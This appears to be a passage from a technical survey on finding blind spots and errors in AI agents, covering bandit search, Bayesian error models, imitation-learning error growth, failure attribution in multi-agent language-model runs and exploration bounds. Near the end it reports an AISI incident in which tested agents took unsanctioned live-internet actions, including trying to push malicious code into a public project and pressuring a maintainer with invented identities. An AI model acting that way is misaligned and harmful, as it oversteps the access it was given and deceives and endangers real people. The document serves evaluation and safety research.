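Random choice would find ten errors in every version. A bandit has to learn which group is best, but this takes few queries if size and type are closely related. With the scoring rule from 2017, the bandit would use roughly ten of its 100 queries on small vehicles and find about 57 ambulances. If size and type are loosely related, it would need more than 200 queries in each group to tell 12% from 8% reliably, and by then it would have checked over 400 of the 1,000 vehicles. If they are unrelated, a bandit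 does no better than random choice, however long it runs.

The count of 57 ambulances also overstates how much the search reveals about blind spots. All large white vehicles look the same to the agent, so finding one ambulance among them is enough to show that this observation is a blind spot, and the other 56 add no new information. Finding the first ambulance takes an average of 1.6 queries among large vehicles and about ten among randomly chosen vehicles.

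Small white vehicles are also a blind spot, because five of them are ambulances. Finding one would take 142 queries on average. A bandit makes few queries on small vehicles because errors there are rare, and with ten queries it has about a 6% chance of finding an ambulance. If the agent then learns to ask for help only behind large white vehicles, it will still drive past one ambulance in twenty.

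A search for blind spots therefore needs a reward that, unlike the 2017 bandit's, falls to zero once an observation has produced an error. This is a stricter form of Bansal and Weld's objection to rewarding many copies of one mistake. Even with this reward, the search needs a rule for how many harmless small vehicles to check before giving up on the group.

### Grouping by what a person observes

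The last row of the table suggests grouping states by a person's description, since the oracle observes the feature that the agent lacks. But someone has to describe all 1,000 vehicles before the search can group them. Han and colleagues' image method similarly needs a caption for every test image. Once a person has written "ambulance" beside a vehicle, checking whether the agent should have pulled over takes little extra effort, so the search saves almost no work.

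Descriptions are more useful when they are easy to obtain. A simulator or a well-equipped test vehicle may record the type of every vehicle automatically, even if the agent never receives that information. The search could then group cases by the recorded features and use the oracle only for verdicts. It would still have to pick the right feature, because a record of colour, speed, weather and vehicle type allows many groupings, and only some of them separate errors from safe actions.

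A person and an agent also need a common way to refer to states. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the agent could ask its questions in a formal logic for sequences of events, or in terms of objects and their properties. A person can understand "an ambulance behind the car" more easily than the three numbers that represent a Catcher position. But an agent without a feature for ambulances cannot use a group called "ambulances" to decide when to ask for help. Engineers can use the description to identify the missing sensor, but until they add it, the agent's warning has to rely on size or another feature it observes.

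### Separating blind spots from other mistakes

*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for inferring which feature is missing. In its Generative Error Model, an observer who knows the full state and the best policy infers the blind spots of an actor, human or machine, from a record of the states, the actions taken and whether each action was an error.

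The model assumes that the actor's behaviour arises in four steps:

1. A list of zeros and ones, the blind spot vector, marks the features that the actor cannot observe.
2. The actor fills in each missing feature with an assumption, for instance that every object is green.
3. It chooses the best action for the world as it imagines it.
4. With some probability, the noise level, it takes a random action instead.

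Bayesian inference then runs this story backwards and calculates how probable each combination of blind spot vector and noise level is, given the record.

For example, suppose an actor should approach green objects and avoid red ones, but approaches nine red objects out of ten. If it sees colour but acts at random 40% of the time, and half of its random actions are approaches, it should approach red objects 20% of the time. The chance of nine approaches in ten is then about 4 in a million. If it can't see colour, assumes every object is green and acts at random 20% of the time, it should approach 90% of the time, and the chance is 39%. The record is therefore about 95,000 times more likely under the second explanation, a missing colour feature. If the errors had been spread evenly over red and green objects, noise would have been the better explanation.

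The first experiment used this task on a 10 × 10 grid, with a simulated agent that could not tell red from green and acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 data points, the model put 70% of its probability on the correct vector, in which only colour is missing. But it estimated noise poorly, with 40% as the most likely level. Modelling noise was still necessary. When the agent acted at random 30% of the time and the researchers fixed the assumed noise at 1%, the model attributed random actions to blind spots the agent did not have.

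In the second experiment, human participants studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes, then prepared 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where nothing distinguished the salt from the sugar. About 24% of the 2,420 recorded actions were errors, with confusions of salt and sugar accounting for roughly 7 percentage points and other mistakes for 17. The researchers allowed up to three of the 14 ingredient locations to be blind spots, which gives 470 possible vectors. The model picked exactly the right one about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess. It did almost as well as a version that was given the approximate noise level from the start.

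This result also shows how hard the task is, because the model got the vector wrong in about 70% of cases even though the researchers had planted the blind spot and limited the alternatives. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that the same record can fit either a blind spot with little noise or no blind spot with a lot of noise, and they recommend building in prior knowledge about which is more likely. The noise category also includes both carelessness and gaps in what a person has learned about the task.

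The model cannot replace the search for errors, because it needs a record that already contains some, but it could guide the next stage of the search. If the record suggests that the agent's observations leave out vehicle type, the search can check other states that differ only in vehicle type, which those observations cannot distinguish. The search can also skip random slips, which more training might reduce, and focus on errors that require a new sensor to fix.

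All this depends on which features the observer records. The kitchen model could identify the confusion between salt and sugar because the researchers had included each ingredient's location in the state. If the observer's record doesn't include vehicle type, a model can only attribute the errors with ambulances to noise or to a feature that correlates with ambulances, such as vehicle size.

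## What changes when an error depends on the path that led to it?

A classifier's error occurs on a single input, but an agent's failure may result from several steps combined or appear long after the step that caused it. This is a problem for any search method in which a person checks one case at a time.

### A robot that runs flat

A delivery robot's state might contain its position, its route and any obstacles, but not its battery level. One delivery round uses 70% of a full charge, which leaves 30% to spare. Today three streets on the route are blocked. At each one, the robot can wait for the street to clear or take a detour that uses an extra 12%. It learned in a simulator where the battery never ran out, so it always takes the detour. Three detours use 36%, and the robot stops in the road, needing another 6% to finish.

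One or two detours would have done no harm. Someone who judges only the third sees the robot turn into a clear side street and keep moving, just as it did the first two times. Showing this person the battery level, 26%, helps little unless they also know that the rest of the round needs 20% by the direct route and 32% by the detour. A labeller who judges each step without looking ahead will therefore pass every step of a run that failed.

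The third street is a blind spot, like the ambulance. The robot observes the same thing there at 26% charge as at 60%, but the detour is unacceptable at 26%. If the state included the battery level, the earlier detours would no longer matter, because the level already reflects them. Unlike with the ambulance, the robot's own earlier actions caused the hidden low charge, and the harm comes after the action, so judging the detour requires predicting that harm.

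### Verdicts that look ahead

The simulated oracle that Ramakrishnan and colleagues built in 2018 avoids this difficulty by judging each action on its long-run value, the total reward expected from taking the action and then continuing as well as possible. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for finishing the round and loses 100 for running flat, 1 for each detour and 2 for each wait. The table gives the value of each choice, counted from that street onwards, assuming the robot took a detour at every earlier street.

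| Blocked street | Charge to spare | Wait | Detour, then the best choices | Detour, then the robot's usual choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 6 | 6 | −103 |
| Second | 18% | 7 | 7 | −102 |
| Third | 6% | 8 | −101 | −101 |

The oracle accepts the first two detours, because a robot that chose well afterwards would wait at a later street. It rejects the third, an error the labeller missed, because that detour is worth 109 points less than waiting.

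The last column shows that even this verdict depends on how the judge assumes the robot will behave afterwards. This robot never waits, so its first detour already leads to a flat battery, whereas waiting at the first street would have saved the round. The run therefore goes wrong at the first street if the judge assumes the robot's usual behaviour, and at the third if the judge assumes ideal behaviour, as the 2018 oracle does.

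A person has neither column, so they must guess how much charge a detour uses, whether there are more blockages ahead, and what the robot will do about them.

Even an oracle with exact values can miss a loss that builds up slowly. On average, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy equals the sum of its shortfalls at each step. An oracle that accepts every shortfall below 2 points could therefore accept all 100 steps of a run that loses almost 200 points.

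### What counts as one case?

A bandit search needs cases that it can sort into partitions and show to an oracle. For an agent, a case could be a state, a state together with the action taken there, a segment of a run, or a whole run.

| Unit | What the oracle judges | What a partition would contain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The action the policy would take there | Similar observations, such as all blocked streets | Mixes full and nearly empty batteries |
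| State with action | The action actually taken | Similar observations with the same action, such as all detours | Still ignores earlier steps |
| Segment | A stretch of steps, such as one plan and its execution | Similar stretches, such as those with several detours | Someone must decide where to cut |
| Whole run | Whether the run succeeded | Runs of the same task or in the same conditions | One verdict covers every step |

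The first two rows are equivalent for a policy that always returns the same action for the same observation. They differ for an agent built on a language model, which may act differently on each attempt.

The choice of unit decides whether errors cluster. Suppose a log contains 600 rounds, of which 300 have one detour, 200 have two and 100 have three. That makes 1,000 detours. By the oracle's verdict, 100 of them are errors, namely the third detour in each round that had three. If blockages are equally common everywhere and at all hours, then sorting the detours by street or by time of day gives groups with an error rate of about 10% each, and a bandit does no better than random choice. Sorting them by the number of earlier detours in the same round gives very different groups:

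- 600 detours with none before them, and no errors
- 300 detours with one before them, and no errors
- 100 detours with two before them, all of them errors

The errors cluster, as Lakkaraju and colleagues assume, but only if the description of each case includes something about the past, such as the number of detours, and someone has to think of counting them. A search cannot group cases by their full history, because two possible actions at each of 100 steps allow about 10³⁰ different runs, and hardly any two cases would share a group.

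Judging a whole run requires no forecast, since anyone can tell when a robot's battery is flat. In the same log, 100 of the 600 rounds fail, and a search that grouped rounds by their number of detours would find them at once. But a person who knows that a round failed still doesn't know which step to change, and may have to watch 100 steps to find out.

### How a small error rate grows with the length of a run

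Error accumulation is best understood in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, in which the agent learns from recorded runs to predict the expert's action in each state. Suppose the agent disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, a run has T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves that the agent's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, while the maximum total cost is 100.

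The square arises because the chance of a mistake and its cost can both grow with the length of the run. The chance that the agent leaves the expert's path at some point is at most εT, here 10%. After that, it may face states for which it has no recording, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step. If all the disagreement falls on the first step, the agent goes wrong there 10% of the time and incurs a total cost of 100 each time, for an average of 10.

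A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). DAgger lets the agent act, asks the expert what to do in the states the agent reached, and retrains the agent on the answers. If the expert could always recover from one wrong action while adding at most u to the total loss, the bound falls to uεT, plus a term that shrinks over the rounds of training. With u = 1 and the same ε and T, uεT is 0.1.

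The figures 10 and 0.1 are not directly comparable, because DAgger measures ε in the states that the agent itself reaches, so it is a different quantity from the ε of behaviour cloning. The gain also depends on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. If the robot waits when it could have taken a detour, it loses a point and carries on, but after the third detour nothing it does will help. With mistakes like the third detour, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound εT² again.

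Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argued that the gap between the two approaches is smaller than researchers had thought. They analysed whole runs instead of single steps. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, they showed that a cloned agent's shortfall is at most about

R · log(number of candidate policies) / n,

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn and n is the number of recorded runs. The length T does not appear separately. One policy serves every step, so a longer recording supplies more examples, and ε tends to shrink as runs get longer. If each step can earn 1 point, then R equals T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T².

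This result assumes that the agent can learn the expert's policy. The delivery robot violates this assumption because no rule based on its observations can take the detour at 60% charge and wait at 26%. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when a learner cannot represent its target, training it to predict one step at a time can produce errors that grow with sequence length, relative to those of the best policy it can represent.

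Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) found another exception in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. When actions are quantities such as a steering angle, a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors in operation can exceed its errors on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even if the system itself damps small disturbances.

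An agent can have a low error rate per step but a high one per run. If it errs at 0.1% of its steps and the errors are independent, a search that samples single steps needs 1,000 queries on average to find an error. But 9.5% of 100-step runs contain at least one error, so a search that checks whole runs needs only about ten runs on average.

### Finding the decisive step in a failed run

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure by a language-model agent that resembles the robot's. In a simulated software company, the agent had to get the location of some code from a colleague called Alex Turner, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and each of those reports is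 harmless if judged alone.

Failure attribution is the task of finding where such a run went wrong. The 2025 benchmark Who&When contains 184 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together. In each run, human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. For the delivery robot, the decisive step is the first detour, because the robot would have finished the round if it had waited there.

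*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best language models available when the benchmark was released picked the right step less than 10% of the time. Numbering the steps and reminding the model of the annotators' guidelines raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 6% to 24% on one part of the benchmark.

The best results now come from tracing how information moves through a run, as in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The system links each step to the later steps that used its output, marks suspicious steps, and follows the links to see which of them affected the result. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent compared two rankings at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The table contained the film that was missing from the comparison, so the system correctly traced the error to step 16. In the developers' own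 tests, it found the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When runs, compared with 17.9% for the same model reading the whole log, and came within three steps in 71.7%.

Some of the remaining errors may lie in the labels. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the runs and judged the human label uncertain in 14, some of which had more than one problem. In nine, the agents had made several attempts, each with its own mistake. In five, it was unclear which agent to blame, as when one agent told another to click a button that did not exist and the other clicked something unrelated. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with 53% of the labels judged certain and 7% of those judged uncertain.

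Wang and colleagues found another flaw in 26 of the 58 runs from a hand-built system. In these runs, a safety filter at the model's provider blocked a request and the coordinating agent crashed. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed an answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the label names an agent other than the coordinator as the one at fault.

### Early errors, late errors and planted ones

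If decisive errors always came early, a search could focus on the first few steps. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, mostly from Who&When, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through and became visible after another 67% of the run. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, they placed the origin before the step that humans had labelled. But a language model annotated the runs, and no person checked a sample of its annotations.

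By contrast, in the 486 failed runs that *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) collected and annotated by hand, the critical errors often came in the middle or late, partly because the agents spent a long time gathering information first. The 400 runs from the τ²-Bench benchmark averaged 29 steps, and the 86 from a benchmark of software repairs averaged 120. How early an error occurs therefore depends on the task, and a search limited to the opening steps would miss many of these errors.

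Researchers can get more reliable labels by planting the errors themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset keeps only the errors that turned success into failure, so the decisive step is known by construction. Models find these planted errors far more easily. In tests by Deng and colleagues on a sample of 300 runs, models that simply read the whole log identified the right step about 70% of the time. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because attribution on them is already nearly perfect.

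This method of construction favours failures with one clear cause. If a round had no detours, inserting one would leave it successful, and the procedure would discard it. Inserting a third detour into a round that already had two would make it fail, but the label would name only the inserted step. In 26 of the 95 natural runs that Wang and colleagues studied, however, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure.

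Rerunning a failed run with one change is a more direct test of a suspected error, and Ma and colleagues built their method on it. They split a run into segments, each containing a plan and the steps that carried it out. In each segment, a language model proposes which step went wrong and rewrites the instruction or the plan at that point, and the agents continue from there. With the same agent system, this rescued 18% of the failed attempts on one set of tasks and 28% on another. Sometimes several different changes each rescued the run, so there was more than one right answer to which step was at fault.

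A rerun replaces the labeller's forecast with an observed result, so it could serve as an oracle for a search. But it only works where engineers can restore the earlier situation, as they can with a chat log or a simulator but not with a robot whose battery has died in the road. A rerun that fails again also does not rule out the suspected step as the cause, because the rewritten instruction may have been poor or the agents may have ignored it. Ma and colleagues could confirm or rule out only 30 to 60% of the suspected errors.

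### Why clean steps are not independent checks

A search that finds no errors still gives information about how often the agent fails. Suppose the robot completes 300 rounds of 100 steps without an error. If it failed in a fraction p of rounds, the chance of 300 error-free rounds would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. With 95% confidence, the robot fails in at most about 1% of rounds.

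The calculation should use the 300 rounds rather than the 30,000 clean steps because the steps of one round share the same weather, streets and battery charge. Using 30,000 would suggest that at most 0.01% of steps are errors, which would be correct if each step were a separate draw, like a photograph picked at random. Suppose it snows on 1% of days, the robot makes one round a day, and on snowy days it drives too fast at every step. Then 1% of all its steps are errors, a hundred times that limit. The chance that 300 rounds would include no snowy day is still 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the data can't rule out an error rate of 1% per step.

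The per-step figure is also misleading for longer runs. If 100 steps use 70% of the charge, 150 steps need 105%, so the robot runs flat on every 150-step round, even if no street is blocked. Yet at 0.01% per step, a round of that length should fail at most 1.5% of the time. None of the 30,000 clean steps came from the part of a round where the battery runs out.

A tighter limit takes more runs, about 3,000 clean ones for a limit of 0.1%. Conditions during those runs must also vary as they do in use. If the robot made all 3,000 rounds in one week in July, the runs would not test how it handles snow.

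## What changes when the agent decides which states are seen?

The search that Lakkaraju and colleagues designed for classifiers can show the oracle any photograph in its pool at any time. With an agent, a state has to occur before anyone can judge the agent's action there, so nobody can test the delivery robot in snow until it snows. Which states occur also depends on what the agent did earlier. Ramakrishnan and colleagues got their best blind spot maps from random states, which they could use only because their test environment, Catcher, is a game.

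### Three kinds of access

Someone searching for blind spots may have recordings of past runs, a simulator that can return to chosen states, or only the running agent. The table shows which parts of the classifier methods can still be used in each case.

| Part of the classifier methods | Recorded states | Simulator with resets | Live runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of the next case | Yes, within the log | Yes, among states known to be possible | No, only of how a run starts |
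| Sorting cases into partitions | Yes | Yes | Only starting conditions, such as routes |
| Lower weights for old results as a partition empties | Yes | Only if the set of saved states stays fixed | Unnecessary, since the robot can drive a route again |
| Workers who submit their own cases | No | Yes, if they know which states are possible | Only as proposals for a run |
| Trying the same case twice | The action, but not what follows it | Yes | Rarely |

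A log of past runs is the closest equivalent to the classifier's pool. The searcher can check what a new version of the agent would do in a state that an old version recorded, and have the oracle judge that action. But the log can't show what would have happened after the new action, so the oracle has to predict it. The log also contains only the states that the recorded driver's actions led to, and the demonstrations in Catcher had the same weakness.

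Simulators differ in which states they let a program choose. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes random access, where a program can query any state and action, from local access, where it can return only to states that have already occurred. Random access requires knowing which states are possible, such as which positions and velocities a robot arm can physically have, while local access requires only a saved copy of the simulator from an earlier moment.

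One training method uses local access, the ability to restart a simulator from a saved state. With some probability, it starts a run from the saved state where the agent is least certain how good its actions are. On Deep Sea, a standard test of exploration, many agents solved the task with these restarts and earned nothing without them. According to *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the hardest part of using such a simulator may be deciding which states are worth returning to. In a search for errors, the obvious choice is states near a known error, because errors tend to cluster. Uncertainty would be a worse guide, since an agent is often confident at its blind spots.

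Resetting the simulator to chosen states doesn't help if the simulator lacks whatever causes the error. If an agent was trained in a simulator without ambulances, the searcher can't find the agent's errors around ambulances there, even with resets to any state. The searcher needs a second simulator that includes more of the world than the agent observes.

With live runs only, the searcher chooses how each run begins, such as the robot's route, start time and instructions. A bandit can treat each route as a partition, but to sample from it, the robot has to drive the route and the searcher has to judge whatever happens. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) adds an intermediate kind of access, in which runs may start from a prepared spread of situations. On a test track, for example, engineers can set up a difficult junction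 and start the car just before it.

### What it costs to get there

Suppose the delivery robot passes the depot gate on every round and takes an unacceptable action there 3% of the time. It goes through an old underpass on only one round in 200, but takes an unacceptable action there 30% of the time.

| | Underpass | Depot gate |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds per visit | 200 | 1 |
| Share of visits with an error | 30% | 3% |
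| Verdicts needed per error found | 3.3 | 33 |
| Rounds needed per error found | 667 | 33 |

A bandit that counts queries, as the 2017 search does, scores the underpass ten times as high as the gate, but if it counts rounds instead, it scores the gate twenty times as high as the underpass. If queries and rounds both cost money, the underpass is the better choice only when a query costs more than about 21 rounds. That could be true when a specialist judges cheap simulated runs, but it is unlikely when a passer-by watches a real robot.

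Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested that the budget could limit the total cost of the queries instead of their number. For a classifier, this would mainly stop the search from choosing long texts, but for an agent it could reverse the order in which the search examines whole regions.

Because one round passes through many regions, counting the rounds needed for each region separately can overstate the total. The 667 rounds it takes to find an error in the underpass also pass the gate 667 times. If the oracle gives a verdict at the gate each time, the searcher finds about 20 errors there without running extra rounds. The searcher should therefore measure effort in whole rounds and choose them by all the regions they are likely to pass through.

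A simulator with resets removes most of the difference. Reaching the underpass for the first time still takes 200 rounds on average, but the searcher can then save the state and restart from it. If the restarts lead to different situations inside the underpass, 33 of them should find about ten errors. Finding ten errors in live runs would take 6,667 rounds.

The searcher can also send the robot through the underpass, or arrange the environment so that it has to go there. If the robot then goes there in more than one round in ten, the underpass is a better place to search than the gate even when the two are compared by rounds. But the robot no longer gets there by its own choices. If its errors depend on its path, for instance because its detours have drained the battery, it may make none of them when the searcher sends it straight to the underpass.

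### When a visit does harm

If a classifier labels a dog as a cat, searching for that error does not harm the dog. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' formula, the penalty for a query never exceeds the reward for finding an error, so finding one never counts as a loss.

For an agent in the real world, the visit itself can be dangerous. The utility of a query then needs another term:

u = 1[the action is unacceptable] − γ · cost − harm.

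Suppose one visit to the underpass in 50 ends in a collision with a cyclist, and the operator values a discovered error at 1 and a collision at −100. The average harm per visit is 2 and the average reward from errors is 0.3, so a visit is worth −1.7 before subtracting the cost of the verdict. A visit to the gate is worth 0.03.

A bandit might well not learn in time that the underpass is dangerous. There is a 55% chance that it could visit the underpass 30 times without a collision, and the average harm it had observed would then still be zero. Unless someone estimates the danger before the search begins, the first evidence of it will be an accident.

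A watching human can prevent the accident, but then the searcher loses the verdicts from the most dangerous states. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured this loss in 2020 by letting an agent play the game Catcher without interruption while the oracle only recorded its verdicts. An agent using the resulting blind-spot map earned much more reward than one using a map built from ordinary corrections. They called this method unsafe and infeasible outside a game, and used it only for comparison.

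As a substitute, Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimated from the corrected runs how one observation leads to the next. Whenever the oracle rejected an action, the program also marked the observations that would probably have followed over the next few steps. In Catcher, the agent with these extra marks did about as well as the one that had played without interruption. Because the marks are forecasts, some fall on safe observations, and the agent then asks for help it doesn't need. The researchers accept this as long as it happens rarely.

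### Repairs send the agent somewhere else

In the 2017 search, only the search's own queries change the pool. An agent's states also change whenever engineers alter its policy.

The delivery robot's log contained 600 rounds with 1,000 detours. In 100 of those rounds, the third detour left the robot with a flat battery. Suppose engineers add a counter that makes the robot wait if it has already taken two detours, and one wait in 20 is unacceptable because the robot is standing in front of a hospital entrance. Suppose a more cautious team instead makes the robot wait at every blocked street.

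| Policy | Detours | Flat batteries | Waits | Blocked entrances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits after two detours | 900 | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Always waits | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |

Both repairs prevent flat batteries, but they also introduce a kind of error that could not have appeared in the old log, because the old robot never waited. The more cautious repaired policy makes ten times as many of these errors as the other.

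A bandit that continued from its old results would go wrong in two ways. The partition of third detours no longer exists, so the search never draws from it again and its results keep their full weight. The bandit would also have no partition for waits.

Some old verdicts change as well. A judge who expected the original robot never to wait would have rejected its first detour, which led to a flat battery. Now the robot waits at the third street and finishes the round, so the same detour in the same state is acceptable. Verdicts about immediate harm, such as driving into a closed gate, remain valid. Old verdicts that don't depend on the robot's later behaviour are therefore worth keeping, but the counts of how often each state occurs have to come from new runs. DAgger collects new answers after each round of training for the same reason.

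Asking for help also changes which states the agent sees, even if its policy stays the same. When the agent takes the oracle's action at a flagged observation, it reaches states it would not have reached alone, and its map may not cover them.

### Errors in places the agent never goes

An observation can be a blind spot no matter how rarely the agent encounters it. Someone with a limited budget might reasonably object that an error in a state the agent never visits does no damage.

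The objection holds only while the agent, its environment and its starting states stay the same. A repair, a road closure or a person who wants the agent to fail can bring it to a state it used to avoid. In Catcher, the agent sometimes started a game close to a bad fruit. The corrections had never covered that position, so the agent had not learned to move.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) offers a criterion that doesn't depend on the current policy. A state is δ-significant at a given step if at least one policy reaches it with probability δ or more. The paper proves that a learner can ignore states below this threshold and still find a nearly optimal policy. Similarly, *SUN* (2026), a recent exploration method, combines a measure of how new a state is with a measure of whether the agent can reach it.

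The proof relies on rewards between 0 and 1 per step. With those rewards, a state that no policy reaches more than once in a million runs can change the average total of a 20-step run by at most 0.00002. But if a crash in that state loses a million points, the average loss can reach 1 point per run, the same as the robot loses on a detour. A search for ordinary errors can therefore leave out states that no policy reaches often. If the errors could be catastrophic, the probability threshold for leaving out a state has to fall in proportion to the harm, so there are more states to check.

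### What it takes to cover every reachable state

Jin and colleagues asked how an agent can explore an environment thoroughly before anyone has said which outcomes are good. Their problem resembles a search for errors, in which nobody knows beforehand where the oracle will find them. They note that some states are hard to reach whatever the agent does, unlike the arms of a bandit, which can be chosen at any time.

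Choosing actions at random is a poor way to explore. In a 20-step corridor where one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start, a random agent gets through without a setback about once in a million attempts. Jin and colleagues instead train policies to reach each state at each time step, using a standard learning algorithm with a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. On arrival, these policies choose their action at random. The method then repeatedly picks one of the collected policies at random, runs it and records the run.

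The recordings come with a guarantee that no policy reaches a significant state and takes a given action there more than 2SAH times as often as this happens in the recordings, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in a run. Because the guarantee applies to every policy, it also covers the agent after a repair, which recordings of the old agent don't. But with 100 states, four actions and 20 steps, the factor is 16,000, so an action that a future policy takes on every run might appear in only one recorded run in 16,000.

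The method needs at most about H⁵S²A/ε² runs, leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, to find a policy within ε of the best for any reward specified later. Jin and colleagues also proved that no method can do this with fewer than about H²S²A/ε² runs. For a single reward known in advance, SAH²/ε² runs are enough, so preparing for every reward takes S times as many. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the extra factor to coverage. An agent that knows the reward needs to visit only the states that matter for it, whereas any of the S states may matter for a reward it doesn't yet know.

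Later work closed the gap between the two limits. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that about H³S²A/ε² runs are necessary when the environment's behaviour may change from one step to the next, and a method from 2021 already achieves this. With 100 states, four actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.2, the formula gives 8 billion runs. A search for errors might need fewer runs, because it has to visit states and collect verdicts but doesn't have to compute a nearly optimal policy. The formula doesn't count the oracle verdicts that the search would also need.

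The amount of exploration needed can fall by a factor of S if the possible rewards come from a short list known in advance. For a search, the list would name the kinds of error the oracle might report, so the reduction doesn't extend to errors nobody anticipated. The reduction also requires a small ε, because Ridel and Cohen's bound has a second term, S²AH⁴/ε. In the example with 100 states, this term cancels the reduction unless ε is below about 0.05.

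A more practical idea is to explore unevenly. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) describes a family of goals for balancing how often the agent visits different combinations of state and action, with weights that let it explore some before others. A searcher could give more weight to states near known errors and less to dangerous ones. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) claims that exploring safely takes almost no extra runs. But if exploring safely means staying out of dangerous states, the searcher learns little about what the agent would do in them.

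All these formulas count states one by one, which is impractical for camera images because they have far too many possible values. Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied a learner in large state spaces that has to find a policy nearly as good as the best in a given set, without assuming that the set contains an optimal policy. They proved that the learner can need an unmanageable number of samples even if it can either return to any earlier state or start from a well-chosen spread of states. They also found an efficient method for one class of environments when the learner can do both.

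That class excludes the ambulance problem because, although a hidden state can have many observations, each observation must belong to exactly one hidden state. The formulas for small environments also assume that the explorer observes the full state. An explorer with only the driving agent's features could visit "large white vehicle" thousands of times and count it as covered without ever having been near an ambulance.

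### When the agents leave the test

Testing every state on a list can still miss states that the agent reaches. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models a total of 122 times on cyber ranges. These are simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

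Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately left the internet open so that the agents could download tools, so they had not escaped from the test environment. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. The test was designed around situations in the simulated network, but the agents could reach far more. A search that sorted the network's states into partitions would have had no partition for messages to a stranger.

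General security monitoring, which AISI had not built for this test, flagged unusual data leaving one of the systems. Staff stopped the runs within an hour and reviewed all 122 using automated scans and expert reading. For 122 runs, reviewing every run is better than any sampling because it doesn't require guessing where the errors are, but a company with millions of runs could not have experts read them all.

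The figure of 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of how often such behaviour occurs. AISI warns that it observed few events under very specific conditions and cannot yet tell when the agents understood that their actions were real. Some runs also had a faulty task description that led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed, although agents overstepped in other runs where they had everything they needed. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages, accounts and materials that later agents found and used. Its actions therefore changed the states that other runs encountered.

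AISI is now adding finer controls on network access, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. With tighter network access, testers can come closer to listing in advance every state the agent can reach. But they also see less of what the agent would do with an open connection, which some users will give it.

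## What does a correction tell the searcher that a label does not?

A searcher chooses which cases get labeled, whereas corrections come from a person who watches the agent and steps in when they see fit. In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues converted each watched run into labels by marking the agent's action as unacceptable if the person interrupted and acceptable if they did not. This rule discards part of what a correction contains and assumes approval at moments when the person may not have decided anything.

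| | Label | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the state | The search | The agent's policy brings it up, and the human chooses whether to respond |
| Verdict | Acceptable or unacceptable | A rejection, never an explicit approval |
| Alternative action | None | One that the human prefers |
| Timing | When the search asks | While the agent acts, often after the mistake has begun |
| No response | A missing answer | Approval, or a human who did not notice |
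| Effect on the run | None, if the case comes from a log | The run continues from a different state |

The replacement action gives the searcher limited information, because several actions can be acceptable in the same state. If a person steers a robot to the left of an obstacle, the searcher learns that the person rejected driving straight on, but not whether they would also have accepted stopping or going right.

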